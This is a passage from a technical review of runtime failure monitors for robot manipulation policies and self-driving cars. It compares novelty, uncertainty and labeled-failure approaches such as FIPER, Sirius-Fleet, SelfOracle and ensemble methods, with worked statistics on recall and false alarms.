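People can usually judge an episode's outcome from its final state, but determining when a failure began is harder. SAFE's annotators marked the moment when they would have taken over. They had trouble with robots that froze, since some recover, and with robots that kept missing a grasp until time ran out. Park and colleagues had four researchers check GPT-5.2's answers for 76 failed episodes, and the researchers agreed with 90.7% of the answers. Agreement would probably have been lower if the researchers had marked the moment themselves, because they saw GPT-5.2's answers first and could accept small errors.

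Vision-language models can also judge the outcome, which would make labels much easier to get. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model saw the instruction and the recording and had to decide whether the robot had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The five models built to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

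Accuracy depended mostly on the visual evidence a task required. The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on whether two parts were touching. On assembly tasks with many small parts, none scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini's average by only 2.3 percentage points. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of one of the strongest models and found that it tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear.

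That bias matters for every kind of reference that depends on outcomes. Suppose a model labels 1,000 episodes, 280 of which failed, and correctly labels 84% of the successes and 70% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

| | Real successes | Real failures | Share mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as success | 605 | 84 | 12% |
| Labeled as failure | 115 | 196 | 37% |

If a success-only monitor were fitted on the first row, 12% of its reference episodes would be failures. A monitor like SAFE would use both rows, and more than a third of the episodes labeled as failures would actually be successes. The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If the labeling model mostly misses parts that are not quite touching, a monitor trained on its labels will learn to accept exactly those failures, while successes mislabeled at random would only make the boundary between success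 and failure less precise.

Human review is still the obvious way to check labels, and even published labels need it. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced the episodes whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. Better sensors might reduce this work. Four of the benchmark's sources recorded force or sound, which could reveal whether a part made contact, but the models they tested used only the images and the instruction.

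## Robots that combine novelty with a second warning sign

People who supervise a robot create failure labels as a by-product, because each takeover marks a moment when the robot seemed likely to fail. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a failure classifier on these moments and combined it with a novelty detector. Their monitor raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold. FIPER (2025), which uses no failure data, combines novelty with the robot's uncertainty about what to do next and raises an alarm only if both signals pass their thresholds.

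### Labels from human takeovers

The 2023 monitor scores predicted states instead of current ones. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. An encoder turns the camera images into a list of numbers, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next list, and the cycle repeats for ten steps. The predictions are partly random, so the monitor generates 200 possible futures and averages over them. Then it runs two checks:

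1. It measures how far the predicted states are from the nearest state in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, the monitor asks a person to watch.
2. Otherwise, a classifier estimates the chance of failure. The monitor asks a person to watch if 5 of the last 10 states look like failures.

To produce the first labels, a person watches every attempt and takes over whenever the robot seems to be in trouble. States just before a takeover count as failures. States during a takeover get their own class because separating them from failures made the classifier more accurate. All other states count as normal. In later rounds, the person watches only when the monitor alerts them, and the researchers retrain the policy and the classifier on the growing dataset.

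A takeover shows that a person thought the robot was at risk, but it doesn't reveal whether the robot would have failed without help. A robot that was about to miss a grasp might have succeeded on its second try. In simulation, a builder could check by restoring the state before the takeover and letting the robot continue. The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence of success, since a supervisor can react late or overlook a problem. Because only one person supervised each task, the labels also depend on how cautious that person was.

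After the first round, the labels also depend on the monitor. If it misses some kind of failure, nobody is watching to take over, and the classifier gets no example to learn from. The novelty check partly protects against this, because an unfamiliar failure brings a person to watch, and their takeover becomes a label. This is a good reason to raise an alarm on novelty alone, even if many of those alarms are unnecessary.

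### What each check caught

Liu and colleagues compared the full monitor with each check alone on two simulated tasks. With the full monitor and a person's help, the robot succeeded in 100% of Nut Assembly attempts and 98.7% of Threading attempts in the third round. Success rates were lower with either check alone, but the paper shows the differences only in a chart. The full monitor probably triggered more requests for help, because an alarm from either check is enough to trigger one. That would favor it in this comparison, since a robot that received constant help might also come close to 100%.

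A stricter test compared the time steps that the monitor flagged as risky with those flagged by a person who watched every attempt. The score is the number of steps flagged by both, divided by the number flagged by at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. The full monitor scored 0.28 on Nut Assembly and 0.32 on Threading, while the best of three earlier monitors scored 0.15 and 0.08. The full monitor and the person still disagreed about most of the steps that either flagged.

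*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to many tasks in a system called Sirius-Fleet. The system uses one world model, trained on many tasks, and a separate small failure classifier for each task. Its novelty check compares states with clusters of states from every round of deployment, including the robot's own attempts, rather than with human demonstrations alone. As with any reference built from all episodes, a mistake the robot makes often can come to look normal, and then only the classifier can flag it.

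Sirius-Fleet also makes its novelty check stricter on tasks where the robot needs more help. A state counts as novel if its distance from the nearest cluster is above the θth percentile of past distances, where

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2(1 − p))

and p is the human intervention ratio. The threshold is at the 86th percentile if p is 80% and at the 94th if p is 10%. (The paper prints p in place of 1 − p, which would make the check stricter as the robot improved, contrary to its explanation.) This is sensible because the same degree of novelty is more likely to mean failure on a task that the robot often fails.

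Unlike the 2023 paper, this one reports how well each check's alarms alone matched the moments when a person took over. The last column is a calculation of what two unrelated checks would cover together.

| Task | Novelty only | Classifier only | Both checks | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
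| Turn off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Turn off a faucet | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Open a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

Adding a check can never lower a measure that counts only how many takeovers the alarms cover, and the gains are about what chance would produce. The two checks are therefore not redundant, but there is little sign that either is especially good at catching the takeovers the other misses.

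One recorded attempt shows how the classifier and the novelty check can differ. A person took over three times: when the gripper was not aimed at the object, when the robot paused at the grasp, and when its arm was too stiff to bend down. The classifier caught all three problems. The novelty check missed the pause, probably because a gripper resting at an object looks like an ordinary stage of a grasp. The classifier also raised an unnecessary alarm while the robot was approaching the object normally, and the novelty check raised one after the robot had already grasped it. Together, the checks caught all three problems and raised two unnecessary alarms. A monitor that required both to agree would have avoided those alarms but missed the pause.

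### FIPER's two scores

FIPER requires both novelty and uncertainty before it predicts a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* argues that uncertainty, like novelty, isn't conclusive on its own, because a robot can be briefly uncertain during a successful attempt. FIPER computes its novelty score by applying random network distillation to the features that the policy computes from its camera images. This worked significantly better than using the raw images, perhaps because the features leave out details that don't affect the robot's movements.

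The uncertainty score, action-chunk entropy, measures how widely the robot's plans are scattered. At each decision, the policy samples a batch of plans, and each plan gives a series of future gripper positions. For each future step, FIPER divides space into cells of a fixed size and counts the share p_c of plans that fall in each cell c. The entropy of that step is

E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and the score is the sum of E over all the steps in the plan. With 32 plans, E is 0 if they all fall in one cell, 1 if half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and 3 if they scatter evenly over eight cells. Variance would be misleading, because a clear choice between left and right can have a larger variance than eight neighboring cells. STAC, the consistency score in Sentinel, has a related weakness. It can rise when the robot settles on one side, even though nothing is wrong.

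FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent decisions, so a single odd image seldom causes an alarm. It sets its thresholds using 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

Most test episodes used changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. In the pretzel task, some ropes had a twist that made them spring back after the robot laid them down, and this could not be seen in the first images. The table gives balanced accuracy.

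| Task | Test episodes | Novelty only | Entropy only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into matching boxes (simulated) | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push-T (simulated) | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
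| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Requiring both signs beat entropy alone by four percentage points on average, but nearly all of that gain comes from 40 episodes on real robots. On the three simulated tasks, with 1,500 episodes, the gain was never more than one point. On the chair task, the false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 7%, a difference of about four episodes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of requiring both signs, because FIPER reports each column of results with the window and threshold type that worked best for it on these same tests.

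FIPER caught 92% of failures, with the first alarm 30% of the way through the time limit on average. It also flagged 35% of successes, far above the 1–10% its thresholds were set to allow, partly because the best-performing version sets a separate percentile for each time step instead of one for the whole episode, and partly because the thresholds came from familiar conditions. Still, both scores averaged higher in failures under familiar conditions than in successes under new ones, so neither responds only to new conditions.

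### "Either" and "and" rules

Suppose a robot succeeds in 100 attempts and fails in 100, and a monitor scores both novelty and uncertainty.

| Scores above their thresholds | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 5 |
| Novelty only | 18 | 15 |
| Uncertainty only | 8 | 20 |
| Both | 4 | 60 |

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 75% | 22% |
| Uncertainty alone | 80% | 12% |
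| Either | 95% | 30% |
| Both ("and") | 60% | 4% |

The "and" rule works best when the two scores detect the same failures but raise false alarms in different episodes. Its advantage grows as failures become rarer. If 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, the "either" rule catches about 48 of them and wrongly flags 285 successful ones, while the "and" rule catches 30 and wrongly flags 38.

The rules also need different amounts of calibration data. If each score has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the "and" rule does too, but the "either" rule can reach 10%. To keep the "either" rule's rate to 5%, a builder can calibrate each score to 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successes instead of 19.

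FIPER's developers tested both rules with three kinds of threshold. Each cell gives recall, then the false-alarm rate.

| Threshold | "And" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% / 16% | 98% / 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% / 13% | 93% / 57% |
| Separate percentile for each time step | 91% / 35% | 100% / 95% |

They suggest the "either" rule for cases where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment. But its false-alarm rate of 95% means it would interrupt almost every successful attempt, so an operator would need the constant threshold or something stricter. They also tried a weighted sum of the two scores, which did no better and added another setting to tune.

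Raising an alarm when either score signals failure can work well if both scores are trained to recognize failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses labeled episodes to train one score on the current image and another on the predicted result of the robot's next movements. With π₀ on LIBERO-10, the better single score had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, and the "either" rule raised this to 0.87 and gave earlier alarms. With OpenVLA, the rule barely changed balanced accuracy, which was 0.77, and FIPER was more accurate, at 0.81. But FIPER's alarms came 81% of the way through failed episodes on average, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting a missed failure as 100%.

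### Failures that each rule misses

The "and" rule misses failures in new scenes when the robot's sampled plans agree. Suppose a robot encounters an unfamiliar mug, and every plan it samples reaches for the same wrong spot. Novelty is high, but entropy is close to zero, so FIPER raises no alarm. The rule also misses failures in familiar scenes when the plans disagree, such as when a robot keeps switching between ways to grip an ordinary block until time runs out. These two cases are the 15 and 20 failures in the middle rows of the example.

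Confident errors may be a particular problem for large general-purpose policies, which Römer and colleagues say "tend to confidently execute erratic actions" in unfamiliar conditions. Their 2026 monitor drops the novelty score used in FIPER, which Römer also led, and relies on disagreement between copies of the policy. Two copies may disagree about the unfamiliar mug even if each one's plans are consistent. But if both learned the same wrong habit, they will agree on the error. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) also uses a single uncertainty score. On nine household tasks held out from the policy's training, its accuracy was 0.79, and its alarms came on average 47% of the way through the time limit.

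An "either" rule based on novelty and uncertainty misses confident errors in familiar scenes, such as a robot steadily putting a familiar cup on the wrong shelf. The 2023 monitor could catch this error if a supervisor had taken over in similar cases. It misses failures that resemble the demonstrations but don't resemble anything that led to a takeover. Sentinel, which also follows an "either" rule, relies on its vision-language model to catch steady errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that includes Sentinel, cautions that its two categories of failure, erratic movement and lack of progress, may not cover every failure. A builder could add a detector for each further category, but under an "either" rule each added detector can also add false alarms.

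## Self-driving cars: normal defined as familiar driving conditions

Researchers who monitor self-driving cars have often defined normal by the conditions a car drives in rather than by how well it drives. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early example that later work still uses for comparison. SelfOracle's reference data are camera images from ordinary driving in sunshine. It is meant to warn several seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road.

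The researchers drove ten laps on each of three simulated tracks. They used these laps to train three driving models to choose a steering angle from a camera image, and to train SelfOracle to recognize normal images. Defining normal by driving conditions overlaps with defining it by outcome, but the two definitions classify some laps differently.

| Recorded lap | Success-only reference | Sunny-weather reference |
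|---|---|---|
| Safe, in sunshine | Included | Included |
| Safe, in rain | Included | Left out |
| Ends in a crash, in sunshine | Left out | Included |
| Ends in a crash, in rain | Left out | Left out |

The third row did not affect SelfOracle, because people drove the reference laps and stayed on the road. It would matter to a builder who used logs of the car's own driving. Choosing laps by condition saves work, since the builder needs to know only the weather, not how each lap ended. The drawback, shown in the second row, is that the monitor treats rain as abnormal even when the car handles it well.

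### From reconstruction error to a threshold

SelfOracle's score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network learns to rebuild the kinds of image it was trained on. It usually does worse on others, such as a road at night in heavy rain. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one:

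e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Here xᵢ is one of the N color values in the original image and xᵢ′ is the same value in the rebuilt image.

To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. They reasoned that if the error at each pixel follows a bell curve around zero, the sum of the squares roughly follows a gamma distribution. The threshold θ is the point that leaves a chosen share ε of the curve above it:

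θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(e) is the share of the curve below e. In their worked example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of recent images before comparing them with the threshold, so one odd image seldom causes an alarm.

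*DeepGuard* (2021) uses the same formula and also treats sunny driving as normal. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) instead sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the recorded errors, which requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Such an assumption can make the threshold too high. One version of SelfOracle, which predicted each image from the ones before it, had an AUROC of 0.92, about the same as the best autoencoder. But with a target false alarm rate of 5%, its threshold was so high that it raised no false alarms in sunshine and caught only 10% of misbehaviors.

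### Crashes in simulated bad weather

Stocco and colleagues ran 72 two-lap simulations in Udacity's driving simulator, one for each combination of the three driving models, three tracks and eight conditions. The conditions were sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle with each of rain, snow and fog. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds. When the car hit something or left the road, the simulator recorded a misbehavior and put the car back on the track.

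They then divided the recordings into windows of 30 images, or about three seconds. They labeled a window dangerous if a misbehavior followed it after a gap of 50 images, or more than four seconds. The gap represents the time needed to react, so an alarm during it did not count as a success. They skipped the 60 images after each misbehavior and labeled the other windows normal. The table gives the results for the best autoencoder.

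| Target false-alarm rate | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate in sunshine | False-alarm rate in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 28% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 32% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% recall alongside a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but the full results show that recall only at the 5% setting. At that setting, a simpler autoencoder had slightly fewer false alarms in changed conditions (10.6%) and a recall of 72%. For both methods, the thresholds worked as intended in sunshine but produced two to five times the target false-alarm rate when conditions changed and the car still drove safely.

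These rates count only the start of each false alarm. Stocco and colleagues excluded false alarms that directly followed another one, because the car would already be responding. They appear to have excluded many windows this way. A version that never raised an alarm was evaluated on 16,242 normal windows in changed conditions, but the best autoencoder at the 5% setting was evaluated on only 8,649. If the other 7,593 were all repeated false alarms, the monitor flagged 53% of the normal windows. The lower rate is fair if an alarm causes one brief interruption, but 53% is closer to what a passenger would experience if the car has to slow down for as long as the alarm lasts.

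### How the weather helped the score

The injected conditions caused the crashes and were also missing from the training images. Stocco and colleagues had trained the driving models until they could complete several laps in sunshine without a misbehavior. The test therefore included almost no failures in familiar conditions, comparable to the robot's failure to fold flat towels.

Novelty and danger also rose and fell together within each simulation. Heavy rain looks less like the training images than light rain does, and it is more likely to send the car off the road. A monitor that measured only how hard it was raining might have ranked the windows well, but the experiment did not test one. The input check from an earlier system, DeepRoad, which compares images using features from a general image classifier, was tested and caught 33% of misbehaviors at the 5% setting.

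The finding that SelfOracle can predict misbehaviors up to six seconds ahead has the same weakness. Performance hardly fell when the researchers lengthened the gap between the window and the misbehavior. This surprised them, and they warn that it may be partly because the tracks contained injected anomalies almost throughout. A score should become more informative as a crash approaches if it responds to the car's own mistakes, but a score that responds to a storm can be high long before a crash, and just as high when the car gets through the storm safely.

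In sunshine, SelfOracle would probably warn of a steering mistake late or not at all, because its autoencoder receives the camera image but not the steering angle. If the car starts to turn too late on a familiar bend, the next image still shows a familiar bend, and the reconstruction error stays low. The reconstruction error should rise only when the car is in a position the human drivers were seldom in, such as facing the grass beside the road.

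### Damaged driving models in sunshine

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested this case using recordings of 265 failures in the same simulator. Some happened in the extreme conditions from the SelfOracle experiment and some in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine, to driving models that researchers had damaged by introducing faults into their training.

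They compared SelfOracle with scores based on a driving model's own uncertainty. The best method was a deep ensemble, which gives the same image to several copies of the model, each trained from different random starting values, and uses the variance of their steering angles as the score. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model many times with different parts randomly switched off. As with SelfOracle, the reference was sunny driving, and the thresholds came from a gamma distribution fitted to it.

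Each cell gives recall, then precision, averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95% / 72% | 100% / 42% | 100% / 100% |
| Milder weather | 84% / 44% | 89% / 91% | 90% / 91% |
| Damaged model, in sunshine | 57% / 65% | 92% / 100% | 93% / 98% |

SelfOracle's recall fell from 95% in extreme weather to 57% in sunshine, and the timing of its warnings fits the explanation above. For damaged models, it caught 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, compared with 100% and 89% in extreme weather. So in sunshine, many of its warnings came only when the car was about to leave the road, much as the towel monitor's alarm came only after the fold had gone wrong.

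The ensembles caught over 90% of the failures in sunshine, so a monitor does not need examples of failures to detect them in familiar conditions. In extreme weather, however, the ensemble of five had lower precision than SelfOracle, although Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles do best under all conditions. They also reported each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best for it on these recordings, which an operator could not know in advance.

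It is also unclear whether the ensembles would raise false alarms in harmless rain. According to the methods section, the researchers counted false alarms on sunny laps with an undamaged model, but according to the results section, they measured precision in anomalous conditions. If the methods section is right, the high precision does not show that the ensembles avoid SelfOracle's main weakness, which is raising alarms in changed weather that the car could handle.

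The ensembles also seem to have been made up of healthy models that scored images recorded while a damaged model drove. If so, they detected that the car had reached a position where healthy models would disagree about how to steer. In real use, the models in an ensemble might all have the same fault. If they had all learned from the same inadequate data, they could agree on the wrong steering angle, just as the two copies of a robot's policy could agree on a wrong action after learning the same bad habit.

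### Later tests with other traffic

Two more recent projects retrained SelfOracle for streets with other vehicles, where a crash can depend on what another driver does. Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used it to look for near misses in sunny simulations that had ended without a collision. They replayed a few seconds around the moments with the highest reconstruction error, slightly changing a nearby vehicle or pedestrian to see if a collision followed. This produced about 88 collisions, compared with 53 for moments chosen at random and 122 for a method that forecasts the paths of nearby road users. The reconstruction error therefore contains some information about danger even when the weather stays the same, but less than a forecast of those paths. Most of the gain over random choice came from one of the two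 driving systems tested; with the other, SelfOracle found 23 collisions and random choice found 21.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested SelfOracle as a live monitor for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The tests varied the positions and speeds of other vehicles instead of the weather. The drives used to set the thresholds were chosen by outcome: all ended without a collision. SelfOracle had an AUROC of 0.782 when cars cut in on a highway and 0.903 at an intersection, compared with 0.872 and 0.965 for a monitor trained on labeled collisions.

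These scores are well above chance, but they don't show that SelfOracle detected dangerous traffic. Cheng and colleagues compared images from the last three seconds before a collision with all other images. At the intersection, collisions happen where paths cross, so a score that rose whenever the car entered the crossing would also separate the two groups well. When three consecutive alarms were required, warnings came on average only 1.1 seconds before a highway collision and 1.7 seconds before one at the intersection.

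With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe images, SelfOracle raised at least one alarm before 97% of the highway collisions. But a highway drive lasted about 550 images, so a safe one would also contain about 28 flagged images on average. Requiring ten alarms in a row reduced the share of collisions SelfOracle caught to 12%.

### A test car that stops for unfamiliar scenes

Engineers still build monitors that define normal as familiar. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes one installed in a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Its Anomaly Monitor checks whether a camera image resembles the data used to train the car's perception models, the networks that identify vehicles and people. It can use an autoencoder or a related network for this. A separate Function Monitor checks whether the camera and lidar models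 agree about nearby objects.

If the scene looks unfamiliar, the design calls for the car to switch to a simpler perception system that does not use machine learning. It groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed rules about size and shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car could then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop. So far this switch exists only in the design. In the tests, conducted in a parking lot, an alarm triggered an emergency stop instead.

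In one test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The perception models had learned to recognize pedestrians, but not ones lying down, and the Anomaly Monitor stopped the car. Aslam and colleagues then added the recording to the training data. On the second run, the perception model recognized the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

This is the intended result, but only if the perception model has learned from the new images. When the reference is chosen by condition, a scene counts as normal once it is in the training data, whether or not the car can handle it. If retraining had failed, the monitor might still have raised no alarm, as with the European traffic sign that a detector never learned. Checking the outcome before adding a scene to the reference would prevent this.

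Aslam and colleagues tested staged scenes and report no false-alarm rate, so it is unknown how often the car would stop needlessly. Stocco and colleagues describe false alarms as uncomfortable for the driver but not dangerous. That may be true of a request to take over, but an emergency stop in fast traffic could cause a collision from behind. Switching to the simpler system by mistake would do less harm than a needless stop, but the car would lose information, since lidar detects shapes and not the color of a traffic light. In the Cage's design, each alarm also starts a recording for engineers to examine, and a remote operator handles problems the car cannot resolve.

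The rarer misbehaviors are, the more needless stops a monitor causes for each one it catches. SelfOracle's 28% precision comes from a test in changed conditions with about four labeled misbehaviors per lap. If misbehaviors were a hundred times rarer and SelfOracle's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.4%. A car that made an emergency stop at every alarm would then stop needlessly about 250 times for each misbehavior the monitor caught.

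## Self-driving cars: novelty scores against monitors trained on labeled errors

Test fleets record many drives that go wrong. When a prototype car can't continue safely, its own checks return control to the safety driver or the driver takes over. Engineers call both events disengagements. A monitor like SelfOracle, which is trained on ordinary driving in sunshine, doesn't use them. Other researchers have trained monitors on disengagements and other recorded errors, and two later projects compared such monitors with novelty scores computed from the same features.

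### Learning from disengagements

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of BMW test drives. It received only the car's physical state, such as its speed, and the number of objects the car had detected. Up to seven seconds before a disengagement, it was right more than 80% of the time. A follow-up, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), used the car's planned paths instead. Successive plans mostly overlap in normal driving but can conflict before a disengagement, for example when the car repeatedly plans a lane change but never makes it.

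Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, compared these inputs on 2,624 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second clips of normal driving. The AUROC was 0.852 for the car's state, 0.872 for planned paths, 0.915 for camera images and 0.956 for all three together.

As with human takeovers of robots, the labels are a by-product of supervision. Kuhn notes that not every disengagement would have led to a crash. The monitor may also learn to recognize difficult traffic. The classifier that used the car's state most often misjudged slow drives that went well and fast drives that didn't, which suggests it treated low speed as a sign of failure.

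The equal numbers of clips also make it hard to see how often an alarm would interrupt a normal drive. The combined monitor caught over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. At 15%, it would signal an alarm for about nine minutes of every uneventful hour.

### Forecasting errors that matter to the planner

Many self-driving systems forecast where other road users will go and then plan a path around them. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) wanted a monitor to ignore wrong forecasts that do no harm. Suppose the system expects a nearby car to stay in its lane. The forecast is equally wrong whether that car turns into the self-driving car's lane or away from it, but only the first error is dangerous, because the second leaves the road ahead clearer than expected.

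Their monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises as the situation gets worse, for example when another car is close. It samples M possible futures from the forecast and computes the cost of each. It then raises an alarm if the cost of what actually happens is at least as high as the (n + 1)th-highest sampled cost. If the other car unexpectedly turns away, the cost falls, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

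The cost-based monitor needs no labeled failures. Farid and colleagues labeled 2,568 forecasts by hand only to test it, and judged 3.5% of them to be harmfully wrong. It had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a monitor that flags any movement that was unlikely under the forecast. On recordings of human driving without collisions, the second monitor flagged 58.5% of cases, while two versions of the cost-based one flagged about 5% and 6%. What a monitor measures can therefore greatly affect its performance, even when it doesn't learn from failures.

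Labels are still useful for choosing the threshold. An operator can define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top share p of the predicted costs. A false alarm is then possible only if n or fewer of the M samples fall in that top share, so

false-alarm rate ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to n) C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M − i)

With 100 samples, p = 5% and n = 1, the bound is 3.7%. The matching bound on missed anomalies is 100% minus that, or 96.3%, although actual miss rates can be far lower. A version that Farid and colleagues set to miss at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of the harmful errors they had labeled by hand. Many of the errors labeled harmful were outside the top 5% of costs, and the best threshold on the labeled data corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

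### Density and error regression on the same features

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, separated novelty from error more directly. They attached two small monitors to the same 128 internal features of a network that forecasts the paths of vehicles and pedestrians. The first is a density model that describes the features of the training scenes as a mixture of six bell-shaped clusters and gives a high score to scenes far from all of them. The second learned to predict the size of the forecasting error. Its labels need no human judgment, because the recording shows where each road user went a few seconds later.

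The training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather. About a quarter of the test scenes were set in rain, snow or a new city such as Tel Aviv. To measure how well a score predicts error, Wiederer and colleagues removed forecasts a few at a time, starting with those scored as least reliable, and averaged the error of the remaining forecasts across all the removal steps.

| Score | Finding new scenes (AUROC) | Remaining error (lower is better) |
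|---|---|---|
| Density model | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Error regression | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | 1 | 0.190 |

The density model was slightly better at finding new scenes, but error regression was far better at predicting error. Error regression achieved 88% of the possible improvement from a random order to a perfect one, compared with 28% for the density model. It also did better within the new scenes alone, where the remaining error was 0.272, compared with 0.462 for the density model. Novelty predicted error weakly here, partly because the forecasts were only about 20% less accurate in new scenes than in familiar ones.

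### A matched comparison for map building

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran similar comparisons on two newer driving models in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. One, LaneSegNet, uses seven cameras to map the lanes around the car. They matched the lanes it drew to real ones and measured the average gap between each pair, in both directions, for the centerline and the edges. They counted a frame as a failure if the average over its matched lanes was more than half a meter. The measure ignores lanes that LaneSegNet missed entirely or drew where none existed.

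Their density model works like the one from 2023. It compresses LaneSegNet's features to 128 numbers, fits 32 or 64 bell-shaped clusters to them, and scores how unlikely a new frame is. The training frames included both successes and failures, so this is an all-episode reference. The competing monitor is a small neural network trained on the same kinds of features, with each frame labeled as a success or failure.

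They tested two sets of features. Bird's-eye-view features are LaneSegNet's internal picture of the scene from above. The image features came from the lower part of each camera's view, where most of the road is.

| Features | Density model, AUROC | Classifier trained on labeled errors, AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye view | 0.729 | 0.773 | 0.044 |
| Camera images | 0.679 | 0.753 | 0.074 |

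The first row is the more direct comparison, because both monitors receive the same summary of the scene. In the second row, the density approach fits a separate model to each camera, while the classifier can combine all seven, so some of the difference may come from combining the cameras. The first row may still slightly understate the value of labels, because Advani and colleagues tried several summaries of the bird's-eye view and kept the one that worked best for the density model.

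The best monitor, with an AUROC of 0.825, was a classifier trained on LaneSegNet's finished output, including the lane shapes and the model's confidence in them, rather than on either set of features. For LaneSegNet, labels explain about half of the gap between a novelty score and this classifier. The classifier's AUROC is 0.096 higher than that of the density model on the bird's-eye view. Labels account for 0.044 of that gap, or 46%, and better inputs account for the rest. When the comparison starts from the camera images instead, labels account for 51%.

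Labels made a larger difference in the 2023 comparison, so their value depends on the task. It also depends on what they are compared with. A density model fitted only to successes might have done better, but Advani and colleagues did not test one. They used labeled errors to set the alarm threshold for the density model they tested, but this threshold does not affect AUROC.

### Why the gap looks larger for a planner

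The second model, VAD, turns camera images directly into a planned path of six positions over the next three seconds. In the main test, a frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 meters from the human driver's, or if it hit a road user that the human had avoided. Of 5,119 frames, 1,606 (31%) failed.

| Information the monitor receives | Density model, AUROC | Classifier trained on labeled errors, AUROC |
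|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | 0.500 | Not reported |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 0.526 | Not reported |
| Planning features | Not reported | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state and driving command | Not reported | 0.753 |
| Planned path and driving command | Not reported | 0.815 |
| Vehicle state, planned path and command | Not reported | 0.900 |
| All of these plus planning features | Not reported | 0.890 |

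Every comparison between a density model and a classifier changes the features as well as the labels, because no row has a result in both columns. The rise in AUROC from chance to 0.844 or 0.900 therefore can't be attributed to labels alone. The planning features combine information about the car, other road users and the map. They are the last features VAD computes before it chooses a path, so they are much closer to that decision than the camera features are.

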